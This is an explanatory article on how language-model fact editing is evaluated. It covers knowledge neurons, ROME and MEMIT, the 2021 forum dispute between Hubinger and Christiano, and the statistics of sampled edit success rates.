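# What counts as evidence that an edit has changed a fact in a language model

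## What a model edit is, and four claims it can be used to support

Model editing means changing a trained language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that it gives a new answer about one fact or a few and otherwise behaves as before. For example, a researcher might make a model name Cork as the capital of Ireland, or put Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. Editing is useful because facts go out of date, and retraining a large model to correct a handful of answers is expensive. It also seems like a good way to test whether a particular part of the network holds a particular fact, since a researcher can change that part and see whether the answer changes.

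Either way, it matters whether the edit did what its maker thinks it did. A model that now gives "Cork" after one sentence may still give "Dublin" after a slightly different one, or may have started giving "Cork" as the capital of France.

### How a language model answers a factual prompt

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, use the example (Ireland, capital, Dublin). To see whether a model has the fact, they turn the triple into a sentence with the object missing, "The capital of Ireland is __", and check how the model fills the gap. The approach goes back to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), which introduced a test of thousands of such sentences and scored each model by how highly it ranked the true word in a fixed list of candidates.

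The model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap. The token with the highest probability is the top prediction. BERT, the model that Dai and colleagues studied, can fill a gap anywhere in a sentence, using the words on both sides. GPT-type models work from left to right and predict the next token, so the gap has to come at the end.

An edit can make a token much more probable without making it the top prediction. Suppose that before an edit a model completes "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin" at a probability of 0.70 and "Cork" at 0.01, and that afterwards it gives "Cork" 0.30, "Dublin" 0.20 and "a" 0.35, as in "The capital of Ireland is a lively city". "Cork" is now thirty times more probable and ahead of "Dublin", but the top prediction is "a". Whether the edit counts as a success depends on the criterion, and *Locating and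 Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used two. On zsRE, a question-answering dataset, the new object had to be the top prediction. On CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false facts introduced in the paper, it only had to be more probable than the true object.

### MLP layers as keys and values

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. At each token position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and each block adds something to it. The attention part of the block moves information between positions. The MLP layer, also called the feed-forward layer, then works on each position separately. Leaving out some constant terms, it computes

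FFN(x) = act(xW₁)W₂

where x is the vector at that position, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, and act is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In the version of BERT that Dai and colleagues used, x has 768 entries. Multiplying by W₁ turns them into 3,072 numbers, and multiplying by W₂ brings these back to 768.

Each of the 3,072 numbers in the middle belongs to one neuron, and applying act to it gives that neuron's activation. Each neuron has one column of W₁, its key, and one row of W₂, its value vector. The better x matches the key, the higher the activation. The layer's output is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. An MLP layer is described as a memory because the key determines which inputs activate a neuron, and the value vector determines what that neuron adds to the output.

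The arithmetic is exact, but whether the contents look like memories is an empirical question, which Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They took 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most, and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. One neuron responded to text about television shows, and another to phrases in which something is described as part of something else.

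The value vectors were less clear-cut. In the upper layers, a value vector's top-scoring word matched the actual next word in the neuron's top fragment about 3.5% of the time at best, which is thousands of times better than chance but still low. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-scoring word was not the top-scoring word of any single neuron in it. Answers therefore mostly come from sums over hundreds of neurons, rather than from single neurons that each store one fact.

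### Ways of changing the weights

The smallest kind of edit rewrites a few value vectors and leaves the keys unchanged. Dai and colleagues did this with about four neurons per fact, which they chose by scoring how much each neuron contributes to the answer.

The obvious alternative is ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training on the new fact and moves the weights in whatever direction makes the target, the new object, more probable. This does not protect other facts, so *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (2020) limits how far the weights may move. Fine-tuning has long been the weak baseline in comparisons of editing methods. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) attributes this weakness to a flawed implementation and reports that a corrected version, applied at better-chosen places in the model, edits effectively.

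Another approach is to train a second network to produce edits. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2021) trains one to predict a change to the weights, with a constraint that all other predictions should stay the same. MEND, the method of *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), starts from the weight change that fine-tuning would make and learns to transform it into a more targeted one. This would normally require processing a matrix with millions of entries, but for a single example, the fine-tuning change to a layer is the product of two vectors, and the editor network can work on those instead.

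*Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also classifies some systems as editors even though they leave the weights unchanged and keep the new fact in a separate memory or in the prompt. These systems can be good ways to update a chatbot, but they provide no evidence of where the original model stored anything.

### How ROME and MEMIT work

Much of the later debate concerns ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method from Meng and colleagues. It is a locate-then-edit method, which means it first looks for where a fact is stored and then changes the weights there. Meng and colleagues searched with causal tracing, an experiment in which they damaged the model's input and looked for the internal states that brought back the right answer. The results pointed to MLP layers in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject's name.

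ROME uses the words "key" and "value" for the whole layer rather than for each neuron. The key is the full list of activations in the layer, and the value is the vector that the second matrix returns for it. For example, the fact to be edited could be (Space Needle, located in, Seattle), with Paris as the target.

1. Find the key. Run the model on short stretches of random text that end in "Space Needle". At the last token of the name, in the chosen layer, record the activations, and average them over the texts. The average, k, represents the subject regardless of what came before it.
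2. Find the value. Leave the weights alone for now. Search for a vector v that, when put in place of the layer's output at that position, makes the model complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Paris". The search also penalises any change in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the thing remains a tower.
3. Write the pair into the weights. Change the layer's second matrix W so that it returns v when it receives k, and disturb its response to other keys as little as possible.

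The last step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here vectors are columns, so W is the transpose of W₂. C summarises the keys that the layer normally receives, as estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v, as required. For another key k′, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k)ᵀk′, which is small if k′ has little in common with k. This is a reason to expect few side effects, and the place to look for them is at subjects whose keys resemble the edited one. The change is "rank-one" because it is the product of two vectors, but it can still alter every entry in the matrix.

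ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, the two methods pursue nearly the same objective, except that ROME insists on storing the new pair exactly, while MEMIT accepts the best overall fit to all the new pairs and the old ones together. In each layer the change is

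Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where K₁ holds the new keys, R holds the gaps between the outputs wanted and the outputs the layer now gives, and C₀ stands for the existing memories. A larger C₀ protects the old facts at the expense of the new ones. MEMIT also spreads the work over several layers: in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, it changes layers 3 to 8 in turn, and each supplies a roughly equal share of what the new facts need. With 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J at once, the target was more probable than the true object in 98.9% of cases.

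Both methods take the key from text that ends with the subject's name, so the relation, "located in", enters only through the value. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* that such an edit is ambiguous, because the rule "whenever the Space Needle comes up, answer Paris" fits the editing objective just as well as the intended rule, "the Space Needle's city is Paris". When they asked three models edited with MEMIT other questions about the same subject, the models answered with the new object in 70% to 75% of cases.

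The choice of key also limits which questions an edit can affect. Meng and colleagues note that ROME's edits work in only one direction. The prompt "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" needs a separate edit because it doesn't contain the subject's name. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) argue more generally that what makes up the key determines which queries can retrieve a fact and what an edit has to cover. In their account, an edit keyed to the subject works for near-copies of the original prompt but is unreliable for paraphrases and reversed questions.

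### Four claims

Someone who edits a model and sees its answer change could be claiming any of four things, and it is easy to move from one claim to the next without noticing.

The weakest claim is that the edit changed the output on one prompt. Comparing the output before and after the edit is enough to establish this, but such a change can be weak evidence that a fact has changed. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) gives an example in which the edit inserts either "XX is YY" or "XX is not YY", and the test prompt is either "XX is" or "XX is not". The model tends to answer YY in all four combinations, as it would if the edit had created a shortcut from the subject to the target word. If the edit had changed a fact, the word "not" should have affected the answer.

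A stronger claim is that the fact changed reliably. This requires the method to work on most facts, which only a success rate over a fair sample can show. It also requires each edited fact to hold across different questions. If an edit changes Michael Jordan's sport to baseball, the model should output "baseball" however one phrases the question, and it should correctly answer questions about whatever follows from his being a baseball player.

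Another claim is that only that fact changed. An edit can score well on reliability and still fail to support this claim. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on CounterFact, the target became more probable than the true object in 100% of cases on the original prompts and in 96.6% on rephrased ones. On prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the true object was still more probable in only 10.3% of cases, against 83.0% in the unedited model. Nobody can test every other fact in a model, so the evidence for this claim always comes from a sample of facts that should not have changed, and its strength depends on the quality of that sample.

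The last claim is that the edit acted at the place that stored the fact. Good behaviour after the edit does not establish this, because an edit elsewhere could produce the same behaviour. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that ROME could install new answers in GPT-J at every layer they tried except the last, with nearly equal success. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness instead of single facts and changed attention heads, which are subunits of the attention part. With the best available edit, randomly chosen heads often did as well as the heads that seemed to encode truthfulness. To support a claim about storage, one needs to show that the same edit fails, or at least does clearly worse, when made somewhere else.

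Researchers mostly report four standard measures. Yao and colleagues formally defined the first three and introduced the fourth. The examples use a hypothetical edit that makes Cork the capital of Ireland.

| Measure | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Share of edits after which the model gives the target on the prompt used for editing | "The capital of Ireland is" → Cork |
| Generalisation | Share of reworded prompts on which it also gives the target | "Which city is Ireland's capital?" → Cork |
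| Locality | Share of answers that should stay the same and do | "The capital of France is" → Paris |
| Portability | Share of correct answers to questions that depend on the new fact | "The river through Ireland's capital is the" → Lee |

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) calls efficacy "reliability", *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) calls it "rewrite accuracy", and many papers call locality "specificity".

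None of these scores is very informative alone. An editor that does nothing gets a perfect score for locality. Similarly, when Meng and colleagues compared MEMIT with other methods at 10,000 edits, MEND scored high on specificity because it had left the model almost unchanged. All four scores also measure the model's outputs, so a method could score perfectly on every one without showing where the fact was stored.

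## The 2021 dispute over knowledge neurons

In April 2021 Dai and colleagues released the first version of their paper on knowledge neurons, the few MLP neurons that contribute most to a model's answer on a fact. They reported, with three examples as evidence, that they could change BERT's answers by rewriting the value vectors of those neurons. One AI safety researcher was delighted by the result. Another replied that the evidence for editing was thin and guessed that the method was too fragile to pass a proper test. The conference version of the paper, published a year later, included such a test, so the guess can be checked against its results.

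### Finding the neurons

The version of BERT in the paper has 12 layers and 36,864 MLP neurons. To find the ones that matter for (Ireland, capital, Dublin), Dai and colleagues take the prompt "The capital of Ireland is __" and score every neuron by how much it contributes to the probability of "Dublin". They score neurons only at the gap, so the search cannot find a neuron whose contribution comes at an earlier word, such as "Ireland".

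The obvious score is the gradient, which measures how fast the probability of "Dublin" rises when the neuron's activation rises a little. This can mislead. If a neuron has already pushed the probability close to its ceiling, a little more activation makes hardly any difference, and the gradient is near zero even though the neuron did a lot. The method of integrated gradients avoids the problem by adding up the gradient all the way from zero activation to the actual one:

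Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ (∂P(αw̄)/∂w) dα

Here w is the neuron's activation, w̄ is its actual value on this prompt, P is the probability of the correct answer as a function of w, and α runs from 0 to 1. Dai and colleagues approximate the integral with a sum over 20 steps.

The formula varies one neuron's activation and holds the others fixed, so the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), the probability with the neuron working minus the probability with its activation set to zero. If BERT gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.70, and would give it 0.62 with a certain neuron switched off, that neuron scores 0.08.

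A high score does not yet make a knowledge neuron. Some neurons will score highly because they respond to the wording or grammar of the prompt, so Dai and colleagues filter them out with paraphrases:

1. Write several differently worded prompts for the same fact. For membership of an organisation, these include "[X] is a member of [Y]", "[X] belongs to the organization of [Y]" and "[X] is affiliated with [Y]".
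2. Score all the neurons on each prompt.
3. On each prompt, keep the neurons that score above a fixed fraction of the highest score. The fraction was 0.3 in the first version by Dai and colleagues and 0.2 in the later one.
4. Keep only the neurons that survive on enough of the prompts. In the first version this meant more than half of them. In the later one the requirement starts at 70%, and moves up or down in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact is between two and five.

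The paraphrases come from ParaRel, a collection of prompt templates written by experts. After dropping relations with fewer than four templates, Dai and colleagues had 34 relations, 27,738 facts and about nine prompts for each fact. They identified an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers, and two for the fact about Ireland's capital.

Step 4 guarantees a figure of about 4.13 neurons per fact, so the figure doesn't show how compactly BERT stores facts. A looser requirement would have given more neurons per fact.

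There is better evidence that the chosen neurons affect the answers. When Dai and colleagues set the activations of a fact's knowledge neurons to zero, the probability of the correct answer fell by 29% on average, and when they doubled the activations, it rose by 31%. For comparison, they did the same to neurons chosen only by how active they were. Setting those activations to zero lowered the probability by about 1.5%, and doubling them lowered it by about 1.3%. The knowledge neurons also differed more from fact to fact. Two facts with different relations shared 0.09 knowledge neurons on average, against 1.92 for the neurons chosen by activity. Two facts with the same relation still shared 1.23 knowledge neurons, which makes it harder to edit one country's capital without changing others.

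The comparison neurons were a weak baseline, however. Their average activation was 2.47 on web text that mentions both the subject and the object of the fact, 2.31 on text that mentions only the subject, and 2.24 on random text. They are active on nearly everything and, as one would expect, have little to do with Dublin in particular. The knowledge neurons averaged 0.49 on text that mentions both subject and object and about zero on the other two kinds, which fits the idea that they respond to the fact. But Dai and colleagues hid the object in the first kind of text and a random word in the second, and measured activation at the hidden word. A neuron that helps to predict "Dublin" for any reason could produce the same pattern.

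### Editing a fact

To change the object of a fact from t to t′, Dai and colleagues rewrite the value vector of each of its knowledge neurons:

new value vector = old value vector − λ₁**t** + λ₂**t′**

The bold letters stand for the embeddings of the two words, which are the vectors that represent them in the model. At the end, BERT scores each word in its vocabulary by how well the word's embedding matches the vector at the gap. Adding the embedding of "Cork" to that vector should therefore raise the score of "Cork", and subtracting the embedding of "Dublin" should lower the score of "Dublin".

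The edit acts through the neuron, so if the neuron has activation a on a prompt, the layer's output shifts by a(λ₂**t′** − λ₁**t**). The conference version sets λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 8, so it adds eight times the new word's vector, **t′**, and subtracts the old word's vector, **t**, once. This shift occurs on every prompt that activates the neuron, including prompts about other things. To limit the damage, Dai and colleagues exclude any knowledge neuron shared by 10% or more of the facts with the same relation.

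Unlike fine-tuning, the procedure involves no training and no check of whether the model gives the new answer, which makes a success more interesting.

### Three examples and an enthusiastic post

The first version supported fact updating with a single table of three edits, about Steve Jobs, Haiti and CherryPy, a Python web framework. The model answered wrongly before each edit and correctly after it. Dai and colleagues reported no success rate over a larger set of facts.

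"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" also describes an attempt to erase whole relations, such as place of birth. For each relation, about 20 neurons that appeared most often among its knowledge neurons had their value vectors replaced with the embedding of the token that BERT uses for unknown words. The model's accuracy on the relation fell by roughly half.

In May 2021 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger recommended the paper by Dai and colleagues on the AI Alignment Forum. He thought it was probably the most exciting machine learning paper he had read that year, and called the updating result "pretty mind-blowing" because such a simple procedure seemed to modify what the model had learned. According to his summary, adding **t′** − **t** to the value vectors changed the model's answer to the original prompt and to others with the same meaning.

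Hubinger expected the erasure result to have the more concrete uses. If the method could be scaled up to remove all the relevant knowledge, he thought it might help prevent an AI system from modeling human beings or the future. More generally, he thought that if MLP layers really store simple key-value pairs in the same "language" as the word embeddings, language models might be much easier to understand than people had thought.

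These conclusions go well beyond what the three edits show. The updating result would support them only if the edit worked because the neurons held the fact, and a skeptical reader could doubt that the edit worked in general.

### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano replied skeptically in the comments. Filan (2021) introduced him in an interview later that year as a researcher at the Alignment Research Center who had earlier run the language model alignment team at OpenAI. Christiano accepted that interfering with a handful of neurons could disrupt the retrieval of a particular fact, and that this revealed something about what the model was doing, but he doubted most of what people might infer from it.

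His main point about updating was that the edit ought to have some effect even if the theory behind it is wrong. The model's answer depends on comparing its internal vector with the embeddings, so adding **t′** − **t** to that vector at any layer should make t′ more probable and t less probable. Adding it to the value vector of any neuron that is active on the prompt should therefore have roughly the same effect. On this view, the three edits could have succeeded whether the chosen neurons stored the facts or just happened to be active.

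A comparison showing that other neurons work less well would help rule this out, but Christiano found none in the paper. He also found no evidence that the edit had a reliable effect or left the rest of the model's behaviour intact.

The table made him more doubtful. It seemed to contain only three hand-picked cases and no quantitative evaluation. He wrote that the researchers might not have cared to explore the effect further, but he guessed that they had tried some simple tests, found the effect very brittle, and left the tests out. He also noticed that all three edits changed a wrong answer to a right one. A model that gives the wrong answer may still rank the right one second, with a substantial probability, in which case a small push in roughly the right direction is enough. Getting a model to give an answer to which it assigns a low probability is a harder test.

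Christiano had other objections that concerned the neurons more than the edits:

- Switching off a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by only about 40% in the first version, so much of what the model knew about the fact had to be elsewhere.
- The probability of other correct answers fell by 0.4%, which Dai and colleagues treated as almost no change, but which Christiano considered large for the loss of so few neurons in a model trained to tolerate random losses.
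- Any reasonable way of choosing neurons would probably work about as well as integrated gradients. One could also search directly for neurons whose removal spoils the answer, and he suspected that the attribution score was a slightly noisy way of doing this.
- Doubling the activations made the correct answer more probable, which is what one would expect of any neuron with a large gradient on that prompt. If the neurons were retrieving a stored fact, it would be a little surprising that turning them up helped so much.
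- Replacing value vectors with the embedding of the unknown-word token was a strange way to erase something, and might have damaged the model more broadly.

Going by the formula, the suspicion about attribution is nearly correct. If the score equals P(w̄) − P(0), then ranking neurons by it is the same as switching each one off and measuring how far the probability of the correct answer falls. Integrated gradients is therefore useful for identifying neurons the answer depends on, but it adds no independent evidence that they store the fact, because a neuron can contribute to the answer in some other way.

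Hubinger conceded several points. He agreed that the neurons did not contain everything the model knew about a fact, though he thought that finding the first 40% or so would still be progress. He agreed that the effect on other answers looked rather large, and he was also unsure how to interpret the unknown-word token. He said he might have been too trusting about updating, since everything Christiano described was possible given the evidence in the paper, and he added that all of it could be tested. He put a note at the top of his post withdrawing some of his praise and calling the skeptical reading quite reasonable.

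He still held to one argument. Like Christiano, he would have expected a network to spread each fact over many neurons. He was surprised that manipulating individual neurons had any effect, and he thought this made the effect more likely to be real. The argument is fair for the suppression results, where a few neurons out of tens of thousands made a clear difference. It is weaker for the updating results, because Christiano had explained how an edit might work even if the neurons stored nothing.

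### The conference version

The version of the paper that appeared at the ACL conference in Dublin in May 2022 replaced the three examples with an experiment. For each of the 34 relations, Dai and colleagues randomly chose ten facts the model had learned. For each fact, they picked a random replacement of the same type, such as another city for a city, and tried to install it by editing about four knowledge neurons. They repeated the procedure with the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

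"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" counted an edit as a change if the model stopped giving its original answer, and as a success if the replacement became the top prediction. It also measured the rise in perplexity on other prompts. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely words, so a rise means the model has got worse at predicting the text.

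| Neurons edited | Edits that changed the answer | Edits that succeeded | Rise in perplexity, same relation | Rise in perplexity, other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons | 48.5% | 34.4% | 8.4 | 7.2 |
| Random neurons | 4.7% | 0.0% | 10.1 | 4.3 |

Ten facts for each of 34 relations makes 340 edits, and the percentages correspond to whole numbers of edits. Editing knowledge neurons changed the model's answer in 165 cases. The new answer was the intended replacement in 117 of these and some third answer in the other 48, where the edit had removed the old fact without installing the new one. The model kept its original answer in the remaining 175 cases, slightly more than half. Editing random neurons changed 16 answers, none of them to the replacement.

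Dai and colleagues also redid the erasure experiment. This time they set the value vectors of 20 neurons to zero instead of using the unknown-word token, and reported perplexity for the erased relation as well as for the others.

| Erased relation | Perplexity on that relation | Perplexity on other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 | 120.3 → 121.6 |
| Country of citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 | 143.6 → 149.5 |
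| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 | 120.1 → 125.3 |
| Work location | 58.0 → 140.0 | 138.0 → 151.9 |

In every row, perplexity rose by a far larger proportion for the erased relation than for the others. But "erased" overstates some of these results. If the perplexity refers to the missing word alone, a value of 28.0 means that the model typically gave the correct country a probability of about 1 in 28, and after the erasure it still gave it about 1 in 38. The model typically gave the correct occupation a probability of only around 1 in 2,300 before the erasure, so there was little knowledge to remove. Dai and colleagues do not report a control that erases random neurons, which would have shown how much of the damage came from zeroing any 20 value vectors.

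The abstract changed along with the experiments. In the first version, Dai and colleagues wrote that the activation of knowledge neurons was "highly correlated" with the expression of the corresponding facts, and stated as a finding that one can use the neurons to edit specific facts without fine-tuning. In the conference version, they call the correlation "positive", describe the whole paper as "preliminary studies", and say they "attempt" to edit facts in their case studies. In the body, they call the editing experiments a proof of concept and leave precise editing to future work. They do not mention the forum exchange, and the conference's reviewers may well have raised similar points.

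### How the objections fared

Dai and colleagues sampled the facts at random and reported the failures along with the successes, so the complaint about hand-picked examples no longer applies. At the 34.4% success rate they found, the method would succeed on three random facts out of three, as in the original table, only about once in 25 tries.

The new targets also address the concern that the model already gave the new answer a high probability before the edit. The experiment took facts that the model had learned and replaced the true object with a random one of the same type. A random city will occasionally be one to which the model already gave a high probability, but this cannot explain 117 successes, particularly when the same targets never ranked first after edits to random neurons.

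Dai and colleagues only partly answer whether other neurons would do as well. The contrast between 34.4% and zero shows that the choice of neurons matters a great deal. It does not fully answer Christiano's argument, which was about neurons that are active on the prompt, because many randomly chosen neurons are not. Neurons chosen by activity would have been a closer match. Dai and colleagues already had these neurons from the suppression experiment, but they do not report editing facts with them.

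The evidence on damage is harder to interpret. Dai and colleagues conclude that the edits have "little negative influence on other knowledge predictions". Within the same relation, editing knowledge neurons did slightly less harm than editing random ones, perhaps because of the rule that excludes widely shared neurons. On other relations it did more harm, raising perplexity by 7.2, compared with 4.3 for random neurons. The table gives no starting values, but if they were similar to those in the erasure experiment, between about 120 and 144, a rise of 7.2 would be about 5% or 6%.

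That is the effect of changing a single fact. Erasing an entire relation raised the perplexity on other relations by 1.3 to 13.9, with an average of 6.6. If the two tables measure perplexity in the same way, rewriting about four neurons to change one fact did as much harm elsewhere as erasing 20 neurons to remove a relation. A likely reason is the factor of 8 in the edit, which pushes the model strongly towards the new word on every prompt where one of those neurons is active.

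Some objections about the neurons themselves still stand. In the later version, suppressing the knowledge neurons lowers the probability of the correct answer by 29%, which leaves even more of the model's knowledge unexplained than the 40% drop Christiano considered too small. Doubling the activations still raises the probability of the correct answer, but this fits a neuron that merely pushes towards the answer at least as well as one that stores it.

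Christiano's guess that the effect was brittle was mostly right as a prediction of how the method would do on a broader test. The edit failed on about two facts in three, and in most of those failures the model kept giving its old answer, whereas the first table had shown only successes. The other part of the guess was that Dai and colleagues had already tried a broader test before the first version and had not reported a poor result. The later success rate can't show whether that happened, and they may not have run such a test.

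"Very brittle" is still a slight overstatement. The sampled test was harder than the original one because the edits had to replace true answers with random false ones, and the method might have done better at correcting mistakes. Dai and colleagues also expected that editing more neurons per fact would raise the success rate, though they give no figures for this. And the effect was real, since a third of the edits worked, while editing random neurons never did.

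An edit can also be brittle if it works on one wording of a question but fails on another. Hubinger had assumed that the new answers held up across rewordings. Dai and colleagues could have checked this, since ParaRel has about nine prompts for each fact, but they give a single success rate and do not say how often the 117 successful edits held across all of a fact's prompts.

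## How many edits, and which ones? Sampling, targets and success rates

The first version of the knowledge neurons paper supported its editing claim with three examples, and the conference version with a success rate on 340 sampled facts. The strength of either as evidence depends on simple arithmetic, how the researchers picked the facts and targets, what they compared the method with, and what they counted as a success.

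### What a chosen example can establish

One successful edit proves that an effect is possible. If changing four neurons makes BERT name a different city even once, then a change that small can alter the model's answer, however long the researcher had to look for a working case. Such a proof is useful early in a line of research, when nobody knows whether a large experiment would be worth running.

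Examples also reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. When Meng and colleagues used constrained fine-tuning to move Liberty Island to Scotland, the edited model described the island as a campus that was home to the University of Edinburgh's medical school. They call this "essence drift" and say it is hard to detect with numbers but easier to spot by reading. Another of their examples exposed a fault in the data that a table of success rates would have hidden. The record was supposed to make a musician, Frank Jakobsen, play "pastoral" music, but the prompts never mentioned music, and GPT-J wrote about livestock grazing in meadows.

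Neither use requires a success rate. But anyone who says that a method works is predicting that it will also work on untested facts, and a few examples are poor evidence for that.

### Small samples and selected samples

Suppose that a researcher tries exactly three edits and all three succeed. The usual 95% interval leaves out the rates that are too low or too high to fit the result, with 2.5% at each end. Its lower limit is therefore the rate p at which three successes in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time:

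p³ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.29

Three successes in three edits are compatible with a method that fails on seven facts in ten, even if the researcher did not select the examples.

Selection makes the evidence much weaker. Take a method that works 10% of the time, and a researcher who tries it on 30 facts and prints three successes. The chance of having at least three to print is one minus the chances of getting none, one or two:

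1 − 0.042 − 0.141 − 0.228 ≈ 0.59

People naturally illustrate a method with cases where it did something, so even without any dishonesty, a method that nearly always fails would produce an impressive table more often than not. If a paper reported that 3 of 30 edits succeeded, a reader could work out that the true success rate was probably between 2% and 27%, but could infer almost nothing about the rate without knowing that 30 edits were tried.

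The 340 edits by Dai and colleagues are far more informative. For a success rate p measured on n independent edits, the 95% interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) to either side. With p = 0.344 and n = 340, that is 5 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 29% and 39%. None of the 340 edits to random neurons succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of at most about 1%, so luck can't explain the difference.

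The margin of error shrinks slowly as the sample grows. At a success rate of 50%, it is 14 points with 50 edits, 10 with 100, 5 with 400 and 2 with 2,000. Comparing two methods takes more data than measuring one. A researcher needs about 430 edits per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true rates of 90% and 95%. Fewer may be enough if both methods edit the same facts, because the researcher can then look at the facts where only one method succeeds.

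### Facts that behave alike

The formula treats the edits as independent, but the 340 facts included ten for each of 34 relations. Facts with the same relation share prompt templates and a type of answer, and on average they shared more than one of their roughly four knowledge neurons. If the method works for the capital of Ireland, it may be more likely to work for the capital of Norway, in which case the second edit adds less information than the first.

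The standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of facts per group and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two facts in the same group. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 2.8, and the error on the 34.4% grows from 5 points to about 8.5. If the edits to all ten facts in a relation succeed or fail together, 340 edits give only as much information as 34 independent ones, and the error is 16 points. Dai and colleagues give no success rates for individual relations, so a reader can't tell which value of ρ is realistic.

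A slight correlation between records in the same group matters more when the groups are large. Meng and colleagues tested knowledge neurons on 7,500 records from CounterFact and reported an efficacy of 28.7%, plus or minus 1.0, which is the margin the formula gives for independent records. But CounterFact covers only 34 relations, so the test had about 220 records for each. A correlation of 0.05 within relations would widen the margin from 1.0 to 3.5 points. An efficacy of 28.7% would still be clearly below 100%, but a two-point difference between methods could easily be due to chance.

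This problem affects language model evaluations in general. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper about a software library for comparing evaluations, Miller showed in 2024 that properly clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as those researchers usually report. The related observations there are repeated answers to the same question, but the same calculation applies.

Adding facts from the same relations therefore helps less each time, and a researcher who can make more edits should choose facts from new relations. Publishing the success rate for each relation would also help. An overall rate of 34% could mean that a third of the facts change in every relation, or that nearly all of them change in a third of the relations and none in the rest. The second pattern would suggest that the method's success depends on the type of fact. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct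 Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested seven methods on facts from nine domains, including art, business and geography, and found that efficacy could vary strongly with both the domain and the model.

### What has to be held out

Most editing methods have settings, such as which layer to change or how large a change to make, and researchers try several before choosing one. Picking the setting with the best score selects for luck as well as quality. If ten settings all have a true success rate of 30%, and each is tried on a different set of 50 facts, the best of the ten will score about 40% on average. A quarter of that score is luck, and on new facts the rate will fall back to 30%.

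The remedy is a held-out test, on material that played no part in making the edits or tuning the method. Several things may need holding out:

- **Tuning records.** The facts used to choose the settings should not count towards the final score. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, followed this rule for AlphaEdit, a relative of MEMIT that confines each change to directions that existing memories hardly use. They chose its main threshold on a separate validation set. Dai and colleagues multiply the new word's vector by 8 without explaining how they arrived at that number. If they tried several values on the 340 test facts, the 34.4% is somewhat flattering.
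- **Facts.** An editor that learns from examples must face new ones in the test. Meng and colleagues trained special versions of two editor networks, KE and MEND, on the training part of zsRE and tested them on other zsRE records. Efficacy rose from 65.5% to 92.4% for KE and from 75.9% to 99.4% for MEND.
- **Relations.** Those two scores are fair for new facts from the same dataset, but they reveal little about unfamiliar kinds of fact. Testing that requires leaving out whole relations or using another dataset. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* does the latter: its authors chose where in the network to fine-tune with 1,000 zsRE samples, and then also tried their recipe on a dataset called QAEdit.
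- **Prompts.** Dai and colleagues used about nine wordings of each fact to find its knowledge neurons, so none of those wordings can serve as a fresh test of the edit. CounterFact supplies one prompt for making the edit and two others for checking it.

Choosing a method's settings on the test records can inflate its score more when the method is sensitive to those settings. Meng and colleagues tried several ways of choosing the random text that ROME places before the subject's name. ROME's headline score, an average of three measures, was 89.2. Leaving the text out gave 86.1, and using more or longer texts gave 89.2 or 89.3. Even if they made these comparisons on the test records, the choice can't have inflated the score by much.

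### Baselines need tuning too

Papers on editing usually argue that a new method beats older ones, and configuring an older method badly helps that argument as much as improving the new one. Meng and colleagues made some effort to prevent this by trying different layers for fine-tuning and, for the constrained version, also three limits on how far the weights could move. But they tested these settings on only 50 randomly chosen records, and a success rate measured on 50 records can be off by up to 14 points.

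They put less effort into testing knowledge neurons, which they ran with the default settings of another group's reimplementation. GPT-2 XL gave the target a higher probability than the true object in 28.7% of cases after the edits, compared with 22.2% before. This result can't show whether the method fails on a larger model that processes text from left to right, or whether settings suited to one model were wrong for another.

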